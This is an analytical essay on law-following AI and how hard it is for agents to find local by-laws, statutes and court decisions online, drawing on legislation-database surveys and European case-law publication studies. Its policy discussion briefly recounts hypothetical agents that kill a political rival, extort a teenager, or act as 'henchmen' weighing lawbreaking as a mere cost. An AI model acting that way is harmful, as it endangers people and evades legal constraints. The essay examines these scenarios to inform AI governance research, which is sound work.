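# Can law-following AI work where the law is not machine readable?

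## What law-following AI is and what it assumes about finding the law

Law-following AI is a proposal for how developers should build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for a user. A law-following agent refuses to break the law, whether the user directly orders something illegal or sets a goal that breaking the law would help achieve. The term also covers the policy of requiring such agents. Legal scholars and AI researchers developed the idea in the 2020s. It assumes that an agent can find the law it has to obey, usually by reading it online.

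Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a street market in a small town. The agent can book the square, invite stallholders, advertise the date and collect the fees, all from a computer. The town has by-laws on who needs a street trading licence, how wide a gap the stalls must leave for a fire engine, and on which days the square must stay clear. But the only copies are typed pages in a binder at the town hall. The agent searches and finds the national statute that lets towns regulate markets and the by-laws of several other towns, but not this town's by-laws. Its developers built it to refuse illegal orders, but it cannot tell whether this order is illegal.

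### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. In its framework, a principal gives instructions and an agent carries them out. An AI agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. Its designers must still choose what it does when those instructions or the principal's interests call for breaking the law. A law-following agent refuses, while what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman" treats a legal prohibition as one more disadvantage to weigh.

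A henchman would still obey most laws most of the time. The article's example is a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because being caught with the drugs would be far worse than a slow journey. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when breaking the law is advantageous. A law-following agent needs to know the content of the by-laws in the town hall binder, while a henchman needs only a rough guess at the chance and size of a fine.

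The proposal is legal as well as technical. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors" that bear duties without necessarily holding any rights, and to require developers to design agents that meet those duties. Fines and liability after a violation would provide some of the enforcement. In high-stakes settings, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law.

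They worry most about government, where immunity doctrines often shield officials and the state from liability, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a government's agents. In one of their two fictional scenarios, a president trailing in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to kill a rival, and the agents hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. In the other, a criminal gang's agent extorts cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old. For ease of analysis, they assume that both stories take place entirely within US jurisdiction. The main offences they cite (murder, extortion, money laundering) are in the federal code, which anyone can read online and which is among the easiest law in the world to find. The scenarios therefore concern agents that would break a law they could easily look up, and don't address how an agent would follow a law that is hard to find.

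O'Keefe and colleagues rank central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) well above "more niche areas of law", and they do not insist that agents "perfectly obey literally every law". They are open to letting an agent take some legal risks, and they are unsure when requiring agents to follow the law is justified outside high-stakes settings.

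The proposal still matters for the street market, even though the spacing of stalls is a niche area of law. Much of government consists of applying minor rules, and an agent working in the town's licensing office would handle the by-laws all day. The core areas also include law that is hard to find. In common-law countries, judges made most of tort law, so an agent that is to respect it needs court decisions as well as statutes. A minor rule can also settle whether somebody has committed an offence, as when trading without a licence is a crime and the by-laws list who needs one.

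### From coded rules to readable text

Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly imagined a different approach, in which programmers would translate a small, fixed set of legal rules into formal code before the machine went into use. Much of the law is hard to translate this way because it depends on words like "reasonable", whose applications nobody can list in advance, so many of those writers were sceptical.

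O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current language models can already read and reason about statutes in ordinary prose "with some reliability", so nobody has to translate them into code first. "Machine readable" therefore means only that software can obtain and process the law's current text. The town's by-laws would fail this test even if they were simple enough to turn into code, because no software can access the binder.

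In the evidence O'Keefe and colleagues give, models are better at applying legal rules than at recalling them. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but language models recalled rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to today's models. But the gap explains why the proposal relies on retrieval, which means giving a model documents found by search so that it need not answer from memory. A model working from memory may hallucinate, or state something false about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the American lawyer whom a court fined $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Better memory would not help with the binder, because its pages were never in any model's training data.

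### What the advocates take for granted

O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to ground their reasoning in "web-accessible sources of knowledge", such as "the evolving corpus of statutes and case law". They list the core tasks as finding the applicable laws, reasoning about them, tracking changes, and consulting lawyers in hard cases. This assumes that the law is on the web and that agents can see when it changes. Calling the law a corpus also assumes that people broadly agree on which texts count as law and that somebody has collected them. Finally, the list assumes that hard cases are hard because the law is difficult to interpret.

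The assumption is plainest in a footnote. O'Keefe and colleagues define a fully capable agent as one that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They write that legal research is almost entirely a computer-based task, so such an agent can do it by definition. That is reasonable for American federal law. In the market town, legal research requires walking to the town hall during opening hours, which the definition does not cover.

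This matters because their case is partly about efficiency. They concede that an agent which had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question would be far less efficient, and that law-following AI would be "much less attractive" if it put a large and unavoidable burden on agents. They answer that AI systems will soon supply good legal advice at the speed of AI. But where the law is available only in print, the burden remains, because someone has to fetch the text and better AI reasoning does not make that any faster.

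Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in a more technical form in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They survey a field they call legal alignment, which studies how to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. (O'Keefe is one of the paper's seventeen authors, so the two works are not independent.) One branch of the field borrows methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason. Another uses legal concepts as a blueprint for building trust and cooperation. The branch closest to law-following AI uses the content of the law as the standard for an AI system's conduct, as if the system were a human actor. An agent selling a product would refrain from fraud, and an agent building a website would respect copyright, whether or not the relevant statutes apply to machines. The survey presents all this as a "lower bound" on good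 behaviour, to which developers can add other alignment methods.

The survey suggests that developers could help agents apply the right rules by giving them "regularly updated jurisdiction-specific legal knowledge bases that can be queried at inference", meaning while the model is generating its answer. A jurisdiction is a territory or authority with its own law, such as a country, a state or a town. This is sensible engineering, but someone must obtain each jurisdiction's texts and keep checking them for changes for as long as the agent is in use. They may be able to copy the national statute on markets from an official website, but they will have to send people to town halls for the by-laws.

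### Choosing which place's law applies

An agent must first determine which jurisdiction's law applies, a question in the field lawyers call conflict of laws. Kolt and colleagues say it could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions live. They leave open who should have the authority to choose, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. An agent could use live location data, what it has been told about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a governing law. Developers could also write rules on jurisdiction into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

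These options can point to very different bodies of law. Say the market's organiser lives in the capital, the developer is in California and the servers are in Ireland. Any of those places is likely to have law that is easier to find than the town's. But the stalls, residents and traders will be in the town, and no court would excuse the organiser from its by-laws because the servers were in Ireland. Developers therefore face a constant temptation to use the law of a jurisdiction with good databases, which is often the wrong law for acts with local effects.

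A single place can also fall under several levels of law at once. A market has to satisfy national, municipal and perhaps regional rules, whereas the survey describes the task as determining the "country or region" whose laws should guide the system. Location data that put the user in the right country, or even the right county, may still lead the agent to apply the wrong town's rules.

### What developers tell their models

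The companies that build the leading models have their own rules on this. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. Under the February 2025 edition, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, models "must not engage in illegal activity", expressly including illegal actions they take directly. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to operate "within applicable legal constraints", including local law where OpenAI deploys a model locally. The applicable constraints can vary with the situation, and OpenAI's example is the location of the developer and the user. The example does not mention the people an action affects, though the wording does not exclude them. Neither developers nor users can override the rule.

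Most of the detail in that section is about content. If local law forces the model to leave something out of an answer, the model has to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. There is no guidance on how to find the applicable law, or on what to do if the search fails. Under another part of the document, text that a model fetches from the web has no authority over it by default. Instructions in such text count as information, and OpenAI adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". A by-law that an agent finds online is therefore evidence of what the law is, and the agent has to judge how good that evidence is, giving an official site more weight than a trader's half-remembered summary on a forum.

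OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 describe changes on teenage users, false premises and other matters, but list none to the rule on applicable law. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganised the guidance around five values so that models can exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He reports that OpenAI's description of the purpose of its highest rules, which nobody can override in conversation, now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm. He thinks this is a change for the worse,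 though the 2025 edition had already listed lawbreaking among the things those rules mostly prohibit. He also notes a new instruction that models should not get round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so an agent that may not book an unlicensed stall may not have another agent book it.

Users still have their own legal obligations. OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

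Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes what it calls a constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the 2023 version, which asked the model to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". This test compares two draft answers and does not mention any particular place's law. Anthropic issued a new constitution in 2026, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action. This difference matters little for the market town, because neither approach gives the model the text of a by-law.

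O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well deployed systems follow applicable laws in practice. As written, OpenAI's rule is broader than their proposal, which would start with core law in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's phrase "applicable legal constraints" has no exception for niche rules, so it covers by-laws on stalls as well as the law of murder.

### The kinds of law an agent has to find

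The street market involves most of the kinds of law that matter here. The national statute on markets is primary legislation, passed by a legislature. The by-laws are secondary legislation, the binding rules that ministers, agencies or local authorities make under a statute. If traders have gone to court over whether a charity cake stall counts as "trading", the decisions are case law. In common-law countries such decisions can bind later courts as precedent, while elsewhere they serve mainly as evidence of how courts read the law. If certain families have held the same pitches for generations and the legal system recognises their claim, it falls under customary law, which rests on a community's practice and is often unwritten.

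Governments traditionally announce new laws in a gazette, an official periodical that records each change as it happens. If a town passed its by-laws in 1987 and amended them in 1994 and 2011, a reader has to find three documents and work out how they fit together. A consolidated text includes all the later amendments, so the reader needs only one document. Many governments now publish their country's legislation in official online databases. In some places a legal information institute, a non-profit that publishes law online for free, does this alongside the government or instead of it.

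### A ladder of machine readability

"The law is online" can describe anything from a crooked photograph of a 1987 typescript to a searchable code updated last night. These possibilities can be ranked in levels, each giving an agent something the level below does not.

| Rung | What it takes | What an agent still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Someone has put the rule into words | A public source for it |
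| Published | The authority has released the text to the public, if only on paper | A copy within reach of a computer |
| Online | A copy is on the internet, perhaps as a scanned image | Words that software can search and process |
| Available as text | Software can obtain the words themselves | Assurance that the words are still the law |
| Consolidated and current | The text includes every amendment to date | Reliable labels for place, dates and status |
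| Structured with metadata | The file has tags for its sections, its territory and the dates when each part is in force | A version that runs without interpretation |
| Written as code | Programmers have turned the rule into executable logic | Nothing more, if the rule is one that fits into code |

A law-following agent needs the rungs up to "consolidated and current". Without text, it has nothing to reason about. Outdated text may be worse than none, because the agent will confidently apply repealed rules. Both requirements can be relaxed somewhat. Current models can read images, so an agent can often read a scan once it has one, but the bigger problem is that a search may never find it. An agent can also consolidate the law itself if it has the original and every amendment, but it needs some way of knowing that it has them all.

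Metadata helps, but an agent can often do without it. The text of a law frequently states its commencement date and territorial limits, and a careful reader can find them there, with some risk of error. The main gain from using language models is that the law does not have to be written as code.

The ladder does not cover unwritten custom or record whether a copy of a law is official. Some governments publish consolidated text for convenience, but the version in the gazette is the binding one. If a website lets people read the law but blocks automated visitors, that law stays at "online", however tidy the pages look.

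A country's laws can differ in how machine readable they are. The national statute that applies in the market town may be near the top of the scale, with every section tagged and dated, while the by-laws made under it exist only in a binder.

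## Surveys of legislation online

*Is Every Law for Everyone?* (Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann, 2023) is the widest count of countries that publish their statutes online. It covers 204 polities: the 193 member states of the United Nations and 11 places, such as Taiwan and Transnistria, that govern themselves without wide recognition. Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann looked for an official legal database for each polity and put it through five basic checks. As of mid-2021, 97 polities (48 percent) had a database that passed all five, and 82 (40 percent) had one that failed at least one check. They found no free official database for the remaining 25 (12 percent).

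Whether that is good or bad news for law-following AI depends on the checks, because the authors had human readers in mind.

### The five checks

They searched roughly as an AI agent would, typing phrases such as "[country name] Legislation" into Google, switching to the local language where necessary, trying the websites of parliaments and justice ministries, and falling back on curated lists of links. Nishikawa-Pacher then coded every database by hand in at least three rounds, in December 2020, April 2021 and June to July 2021. Hamann checked about 35 percent of the codings and found few mistakes. Government websites often go down, so they counted a database with a dead address as missing only if the errors persisted for several months.

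| Check | What earned a yes | Share of the 204 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Free availability | An official site offers statutes without payment, registration or login | 88% |
| Title search | A search box finds statutes, and only statutes, by words in their titles | 65% |
| Full-text search | The same, for words anywhere in the statute | 50% |
| Reusable text | Readers can select and copy the words | 78% |
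| Plausible completeness | The collection claims to be complete or looks it, with no obvious gaps | 66% |

Legislation counted as freely available if any official body's website provided it, even if the site linked to only a handful of laws. The 25 polities that still failed include Chad, whose online official journal was empty; Zimbabwe, whose database consisted of an input screen that never returned a result; and São Tomé and Príncipe, whose site was "under construction" throughout.

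The published results contain a few errors. According to the appendix, Grenada and Antigua and Barbuda only let readers browse their laws alphabetically, so each should have lost a point, yet both are among the 97. The appendix also lists Guatemala as requiring registration, which should have meant a score of zero, but it has three points in the main list. Errors on this scale do not change the overall results, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single country's score.

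Europe did best by a wide margin. Among its recognised states, only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and North Macedonia missed the top score. In Africa the most common score was zero, and 10 of 55 polities passed every check. The Americas, Asia and Oceania were in between. Full marks were the most common result in each, but each also had countries that scored zero. Countries with more wealth or internet use tended to have better databases. All members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, passed all five checks except Israel, Costa Rica and Colombia. These tendencies are loose, since Mali, Madagascar and Turkmenistan got full marks while Kuwait got zero and Saudi Arabia two out of five.

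### Search boxes and gaps

More polities failed the check for full-text search than any other, but search is probably the feature an agent can most easily do without. An agent that can open all two thousand statutes in a collection can build its own index, where a person would need a search box.

So it is worth asking how many polities had a free official database with copyable text and no obvious gaps, whatever its search functions were like. Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann don't give that number, but their statistics imply it. For two yes-or-no checks with pass rates *p* and *q* and a correlation *r* between them, the share passing both is

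*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

Of the polities surveyed, 78 percent passed the test for reusable text and 66 percent passed the test for plausible completeness. If the two results were independent, 51 percent would have passed both. The reported correlation of 0.59 adds 12 percentage points, bringing the share to about 63 percent, or some 128 polities. A developer who wanted to build a library of the world's statutes in 2021 would therefore have found usable official material in nearly two thirds of polities.

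The 78 percent figure also makes text reuse look like a bigger obstacle than it was, because a polity with no database automatically failed that check too. Of the 179 polities with a database, around 158 let readers copy the text. The others mostly offered scanned images, and Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann saw some so poor that even advanced character recognition would have trouble reading them.

Gaps are a more serious problem, and a better model cannot fix them. Panama's database listed 42 documents, Niger's 13, Ethiopia's 12 and Guinea-Bissau's four. Ghana's list stopped in 2017 and Belize's began in 2015. Colombia's gazettes were missing for 2001 to 2010 and for 2012 to 2015. An agent that searched Ethiopia's 12 documents for a rule on street trading would find none, and it could not tell from the website whether Ethiopia had no such rule or had not uploaded it. An empty site is safer in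 one respect, because the law must obviously be somewhere else.

The completeness check catches only gaps like these, and would pass a database missing one statute in twenty. Nobody has a list of every statute in every country, so the coders marked a database as complete if it claimed to be and was not obviously limited, or if it looked about the right size for the country.

### Whether the text is current

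A law-following agent needs text that is consolidated and up to date, and none of the five checks tests for that. Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann considered asking whether databases showed when each statute took effect, whether it was still in force and what had amended it. They decided against it because they wanted a minimum standard they could apply everywhere. A country that scores five has therefore reached "available as text" on the ladder of machine readability, and some of the 97 may be no higher.

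The Global Open Data Index, an earlier ranking of how openly governments publish data, did cover whether laws were up to date. This was one of six principles on which its last edition, from 2016, rated legislation in 94 countries. The others were whether the laws were publicly available, free of charge, openly licensed, machine readable and downloadable in bulk. Ten countries met all six, and most scored less than half the available marks. To qualify for the ranking, a country had to put the content of its laws online, along with the amendments and the date of the last one.

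The counts of ten countries in 2016 and 97 in 2021 use different criteria, so the increase does not show progress. The 2016 criteria are too strict for assessing whether an agent can look up one statute for one user. The agent can manage without an open licence or a bulk download, though both matter a good deal to a company assembling a legal database. The 2021 criteria are too lenient, and neither survey counts only the countries with current, consolidated text.

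### Law outside the count

The survey also covers only national statutes of general application. Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann expressly exclude decrees, edicts and by-laws, so the survey does not cover the by-laws in the town hall binder. Turkey passed because its statutes were available as copyable text, even though its presidential decrees were available only as scans.

State and provincial laws are missing too, as are court decisions. In the United States, the states make nearly all contract, property and tort law, yet the country's score rests on the federal code. The authors were not convinced that an untrained person could find even federal law, which is spread over several official websites.

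The survey describes its result as a "lower bound" on public access to law and suggests that a country whose national statutes are hard to find is unlikely to do better with its local rules. It also notes that a country can have an excellent national database and unpublished by-laws. For an agent that has to obey all the applicable law, 48 percent is therefore closer to an upper bound, because it counts polities that passed on their most prominent texts, and some of those would fail on the rest.

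The survey understates how much law an agent can find online, because it did not count private websites, however good they were. It left out apparently comprehensive ones for Azerbaijan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ethiopia, on the grounds that an unofficial publisher has no authority to say what the law is and may run out of money. An agent can still read such a site and treat it as evidence. It can also use the collections that international organisations keep on particular subjects. The UN's database of food and agriculture law covers 200 countries, the World Intellectual Property Organization's covers 199, and the International Labour Organization's covers 196. An agent drafting an employment contract in Chad might find the labour law it needs even though Chad's own official journal was blank.

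### Counting people instead of countries

A count of polities gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. For this reason, Our World in Data's *Rule of Law index* offers both an average across countries, which describes the typical country, and an average weighted by population, which is closer to the average person's experience. The weighted average is arguably more useful for law-following AI, since agents will work mostly where people are.

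The table applies approximate 2025 populations, close to the UN's estimates, to the survey's results from mid-2021.

| Result in mid-2021 | Polities | Share of polities | People | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all five checks | 97 | 48% | 4.9 billion | 59% |
| Had a database that fell short | 82 | 40% | 2.7 billion | 32% |
| No free official database found | 25 | 12% | 0.7 billion | 8% |

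A clear majority of people live in countries that passed, although a slight majority of countries did not. This is mostly because of India. Its 1.46 billion people make up 30 percent of everyone in the top row, and if its database had failed a single check, the share of people would have dropped from 59 to 41 percent. China has almost as many people and scored three out of five. Had it passed, the share would have risen to about 76 percent. The result is not very stable, since it can swing by 35 points depending on how two websites are coded. India, like the United States, is also a federation whose states make a great deal of law that the coders never looked at.

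Weighting by population barely changes Africa's pass rate. The ten African countries that passed have about 17 percent of the continent's people, which is close to their share of its countries. Weighting does increase the share without a database. The survey found no free official database for a third of African polities, but that group includes Nigeria, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and has about two fifths of the continent's population.

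### Measures from 2025 and 2026

The findings above describe websites as they were more than five years ago, and governments have put a lot more online since then. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that the average score in the UN's 2026 E-Government Survey, which covers 194 countries, rose 4.6 percent in two years, and Africa's rose 10.5 percent. This is only weak evidence that African legal databases have improved too, because the score combines online services, telecommunications and human capital. Saudi Arabia is among the top ten countries and may well have repaired its legal database since 2021, but a country could rank high on those three components with few laws in its database.

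The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global association of parliaments, published a World e-Parliament Report in November 2026. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, describes it as a survey of 118 chambers in 89 countries about how they adopt digital tools, including AI. According to allAfrica's *South Africa, Ghana, Kenya Top 2025 Africa Open Parliament Index*, a network of monitoring groups rated 33 African parliaments on transparency, public participation and accountability, and placed Ghana's second. Yet when Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann looked at Ghana's official list of laws, it ended in 2017. A parliament can be open about its debates and votes but slow to post the finished statutes.

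The World Justice Project, which measures the rule of law around the world, has the closest measure, a score for "publicized laws and government data" based on surveys of experts and the general public. Such surveys are a sensible way to learn whether people feel they can find out what the law is, but people may feel that way because they have a good library or a helpful clerk, which an AI agent does not have. None of these newer measures involves trying out each country's legal database, so the 2021 survey has no real successor.

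### The African Law Index

Africa has a second measure, the African Law Index, which rates 55 countries on access to legislation, case law and gazettes. Its publisher, AfricanLII, is a programme based at the University of Cape Town that supports the continent's legal information institutes. To count as fully open, material must be publicly available, free, openly licensed, up to date and machine readable. The index covers court decisions and whether material is up to date, both of which Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann left out.

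Nyehita (2023), in *Right to Access Legal Information in Africa*, set out the results in December 2023. Eight countries provided all three kinds of law: Kenya, Namibia, Uganda, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Algeria and Côte d'Ivoire. Another 11 provided two kinds and 14 provided one, while 21 provided nothing. (These add up to 54 countries, so one has gone missing somewhere.)

Kenya scored highest, at 93 percent overall, including 100 percent for legislation and 96 percent for case law. Rwanda had the best score for gazettes, at 91 percent. Nyehita identifies gazettes as the weakest area across Africa, which makes it harder for an agent to piece together an unconsolidated statute.

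A country could provide all three kinds of law without providing them well. South Africa, one of the eight that provided all three, scored 74 percent overall. Nyehita works with AfricanLII, which has helped set up many of the websites the index assesses, so the index is partly a report by insiders on their own field. They know the sites better than any outsider could, but they also have an interest in showing that the problem is large and that their approach works.

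Laws.Africa is AfricanLII's partner in helping governments publish their law. Its *Open Access to African Legal Information* cites the same index but reports that over 90 percent of countries do not provide "the essentials of free access to legal information". By Nyehita's numbers, 47 of the 55 countries, or 85 percent, lacked the full set. A share above 90 percent would mean that at most five countries had it.

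The most likely explanation is that the Laws.Africa claim is older. The page is undated, but the usage figures beside the claim are from 2020, and three or more countries could easily have filled their gaps in the following years. Laws.Africa may instead define "the essentials" more strictly, for instance by requiring all three kinds of law to be openly licensed and current. Either way, 85 percent is the better figure because it comes with a date and a list of countries.

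### Uganda, Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire

The 2021 survey gives a similar result for all but three of the eight countries at the top of the African index.

| Country | Official database in mid-2021, out of 5 | African Law Index, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5 | 93% |
| Namibia | 5 | 89% |
| Uganda | 2 | 83% |
| Rwanda | 2 | 75% |
| South Africa | 5 | 74% |
| Tanzania | 4 | All three kinds of law |
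| Algeria | 5 | All three kinds of law |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 0 | All three kinds of law |

Conversely, Benin, Gabon, Madagascar, Mali, Togo and Tunisia had full marks for their statutes in 2021 but are not among the eight. This is easy to explain, since a country can have a good collection of statutes and still not publish its judgments or gazettes.

Uganda is harder to explain by change over time, because it already had a substantial legal website. Researchers from the British non-profit mySociety visited in early 2019, and mySociety's *The state of African Legal Information Institutes* describes Uganda's institute as relatively well established, with a comparatively high number of users. AfricanLII's *LIIs in Africa Impact Report 2020* (2022) lists the institute as part of the judiciary, so it should have been eligible under the survey's rules, which accepted any official body's website.

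Zimbabwe, Lesotho and Eswatini fit the same pattern. AfricanLII's list for 2020 has institutes within the judiciary or government in all three, but in the survey they scored zero, one and two respectively, and the coders found just three documents for Eswatini. The coders seem to have scored some other government website, or to have taken the institutes for private ones. Alternatively, the institutes may have had plenty of judgments at the time but few statutes, in which case the low scores would be fair. On balance, a difference of method looks like the better explanation for Uganda.

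If so, the coders made this error even though they were careful, and they were using an ordinary search engine. An agent that searched for Ugandan legislation in the same way could have found the same weak site and concluded that Uganda had published very little. An agent could just as easily make the reverse error. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian has described most of the databases that African parliaments maintain as incomplete and out of date, and an agent that found one of those first might mistake it for all of the law.

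For Côte d'Ivoire, change over time is more plausible. In 2020 and 2021 its official portal led only to a login form, so it automatically scored zero. By the end of 2023, someone may have removed the login or put the laws on another site. AfricanLII's list for 2020 includes no institute there, so the coders are unlikely to have overlooked one. However, AfricanLII and Laws.Africa run a joint website of digitised African gazettes. If the index gave credit for unofficial copies, part of the improvement may be the work of the index's own compilers.

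Both explanations could apply to Rwanda. It had no institute on the 2020 list either, and a new or improved website could have raised its result in the two and a half years between the measurements. But its best result in the index was for gazettes, and a good collection of gazettes counts for little under the survey's checks. If a government publishes its laws as complete gazette issues, a reader can have the full text of every law and still be unable to search for a statute by its title.

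## Studies of which court decisions are published

An agent with the current, consolidated text of every statute in a country could still get the law wrong, because courts settle much of what statutes leave open, such as whether a charity cake stall counts as "trading". This is nearly as true in much of continental Europe, where earlier decisions don't formally bind later courts, as in common-law countries.

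### Case law without binding precedent

*Case Law Matters, and So Should Access* (Chvojka, 2026) uses the Czech Republic as a case study. It is a civil-law country, but the decisions of its highest courts complement legislation and at times fill gaps in statutes or override them. According to ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, the Czech Supreme Administrative Court held in 2008 that the settled case law of the highest courts is in substance a legal norm. A change in that case law therefore works like an amendment to a law. An agent that checks only for amendments would miss the change because the wording of the statute stays the same.

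Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 1997 that publishing court decisions is comparable in importance to promulgating legislation, because decisions make statutes concrete and develop the law. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report to the country's freedom-of-information commissioners, presents the ruling at length. The report also cites a rule that when a higher administrative court declares a regulation invalid, the decision binds everyone, and the losing authority must publish the outcome in the same way it would have to publish the regulation. A town that announces its by-laws on paper may therefore use paper to announce that a court has declared one void.

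Chvojka thinks the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the EU are inconsistent about the publication of court decisions. Both treat national decisions as "law" in substance, yet their standards centre on public pronouncement and occasional reporting. He argues that states should have a duty to publish the decisions of lower courts as well as the highest ones online, free and permanently.

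### What EU courts published in 2016

The broadest comparison of actual practice, *Online Publication of Court Decisions in Europe* (Van Opijnen, Peruginelli and colleagues, 2017), covered all 28 countries then in the EU. Institutions in 23 of them answered a questionnaire between April and June 2016, and desk research supplied the rest. It counted only websites that every citizen could use for free.

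Nearly all constitutional courts published all their decisions. Almost 80 percent of the high administrative courts and a little over 60 percent of the supreme courts published all or nearly all of theirs. But in more than half the countries, the district courts, appeal courts and ordinary administrative courts published nothing, or no substantial selection. According to the study's country table, district courts published more or less everything in only seven countries (Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania and Slovakia).

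Courts choose what to publish in two ways. Under negative selection, as van Opijnen and colleagues call it, a court publishes every decision unless there is a reason not to, such as protecting a child. Under positive selection, it publishes only decisions that meet some criterion, often a vague one like general interest. But these rules are a poor guide to what courts actually publish. Italy had negative selection for every type of court, yet its supreme court and lower courts got the study's lowest mark for what they put online. Portugal had no rules and did rather well. So an AI agent cannot infer from a statute requiring publication that the decisions are online.

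The study gave its top mark to Germany's Constitutional Court, but *The Blank Sheet* (Engel, 2025) found that more than 90 percent of that court's rulings come without written reasons and never become public. The two findings may be compatible, since readers can learn little from a ruling without reasons. But Engel also found that the type of case and the justices' characteristics help predict which rulings get reasons, so the public rulings are not a random sample.

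An agent reading a decision online may also be unable to tell whether it still stands, a problem similar to that of unconsolidated statutes. A higher court may have overturned the judgment, or an appeal may be pending, and most of the databases in the 2017 study gave no information about appeals. Estonia avoided the problem by publishing only final decisions. The Dutch database linked a judgment to the later ruling on appeal but did not show pending appeals.

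### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) addressed many of these problems in its *Guidelines for the Online Publication of Judicial Decisions* (2024). The Council is a human rights organisation with more member countries than the EU. The guidelines describe the older European tradition as publishing the decisions of the highest courts and perhaps some leading cases from lower courts. They replace it with the aim of publishing all decisions from all courts online.

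CEPEJ wants each country to have a single portal, free and without registration. Courts should export the full text of decisions from their case management systems as structured, machine-readable files. The portal should show whether a decision is final or has been overturned, and link it to the earlier and later decisions in the same case. Standard labels should help readers find the decisions that matter to them.

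A database built this way would give an agent nearly everything it needs from case law. But the guidelines are advice to governments, and CEPEJ presents full publication as an objective with no deadline.

### Germany

Germany is a long way from that objective. SWR Data Lab, the data team of a public broadcaster, compared the number of judgments in official databases with the number that courts handed down in 2023 and 2024. Bitkom's *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026) reports that the databases contained about 3.5 percent of judgments from civil and administrative courts overall, and about 1.3 percent of those in civil cases at the regional courts. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, citing the same analysis, reports 8.2 percent for the higher regional courts and 67.3 percent for the higher administrative courts. Bavaria published the largest share, at 5.6 percent, and Rhineland-Palatinate the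 smallest, at 1.5 percent. The highest federal courts publish every decision with reasons.

SWR's count excludes the local courts, which are the lowest tier, and the criminal, labour and tax courts. German disputes over rented homes, including evictions, start in the local courts and go on appeal to the regional courts, which publish about one civil case in 77. Heese (2021) names tenancy law as one of the fields that published decisions cover worst.

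It is also unclear what should count as a decision. Courts issue many short orders, such as those closing a case after the claimant withdraws, and counting them makes the published share look smaller. Hamann, who co-wrote the 2021 survey of legislation databases, collected older figures from several studies, which put the share at 0.25 percent in 1971 and 0.53 percent in 2017. Differences in counting are one reason not to read a trend into these figures, and could explain much of the gap between 0.53 and 3.5 percent.

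Officials say they publish so little mainly because of the work involved. Removing names and checking the result can take up to three hours for a single judgment. Many judges also regard first-instance decisions as routine and of no interest to outsiders. Some states publish mainly when somebody asks for a particular decision. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit notes that nobody can ask for a decision without knowing that it exists, and the same applies to an AI agent.

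AI may reduce the work of anonymising decisions. In May 2026 Bavaria began a project to anonymise and publish 50,000 decisions over the coming years with an AI tool, and Hesse and Baden-Württemberg have used another since December 2025. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital companies, concludes that anonymisation is no longer a reason to hold decisions back. Some of its members would build products on these decisions. Berlin, Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate, whose judges would have to sign off the results, say that staff still have to check every decision in full, so the software saves too little to justify its cost. Bavaria's project should show which view is more accurate.

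### France

In 2017 van Opijnen and colleagues gave France's appeal and district courts their lowest mark, two steps below their German counterparts. France has since moved ahead of Germany, at least on paper. A French law of 2016 made free online publication the default for court decisions, and the government phased it in, starting with the highest courts. *Les institutions judiciaires* sets out the timetable as amended in June 2023. The Cour de cassation (the highest court for civil and criminal cases) came first, in September 2021, followed by the civil decisions of the appeal courts in April 2022. The commercial courts were due at the end of 2024, and the main first-instance courts and employment tribunals in September 2025.

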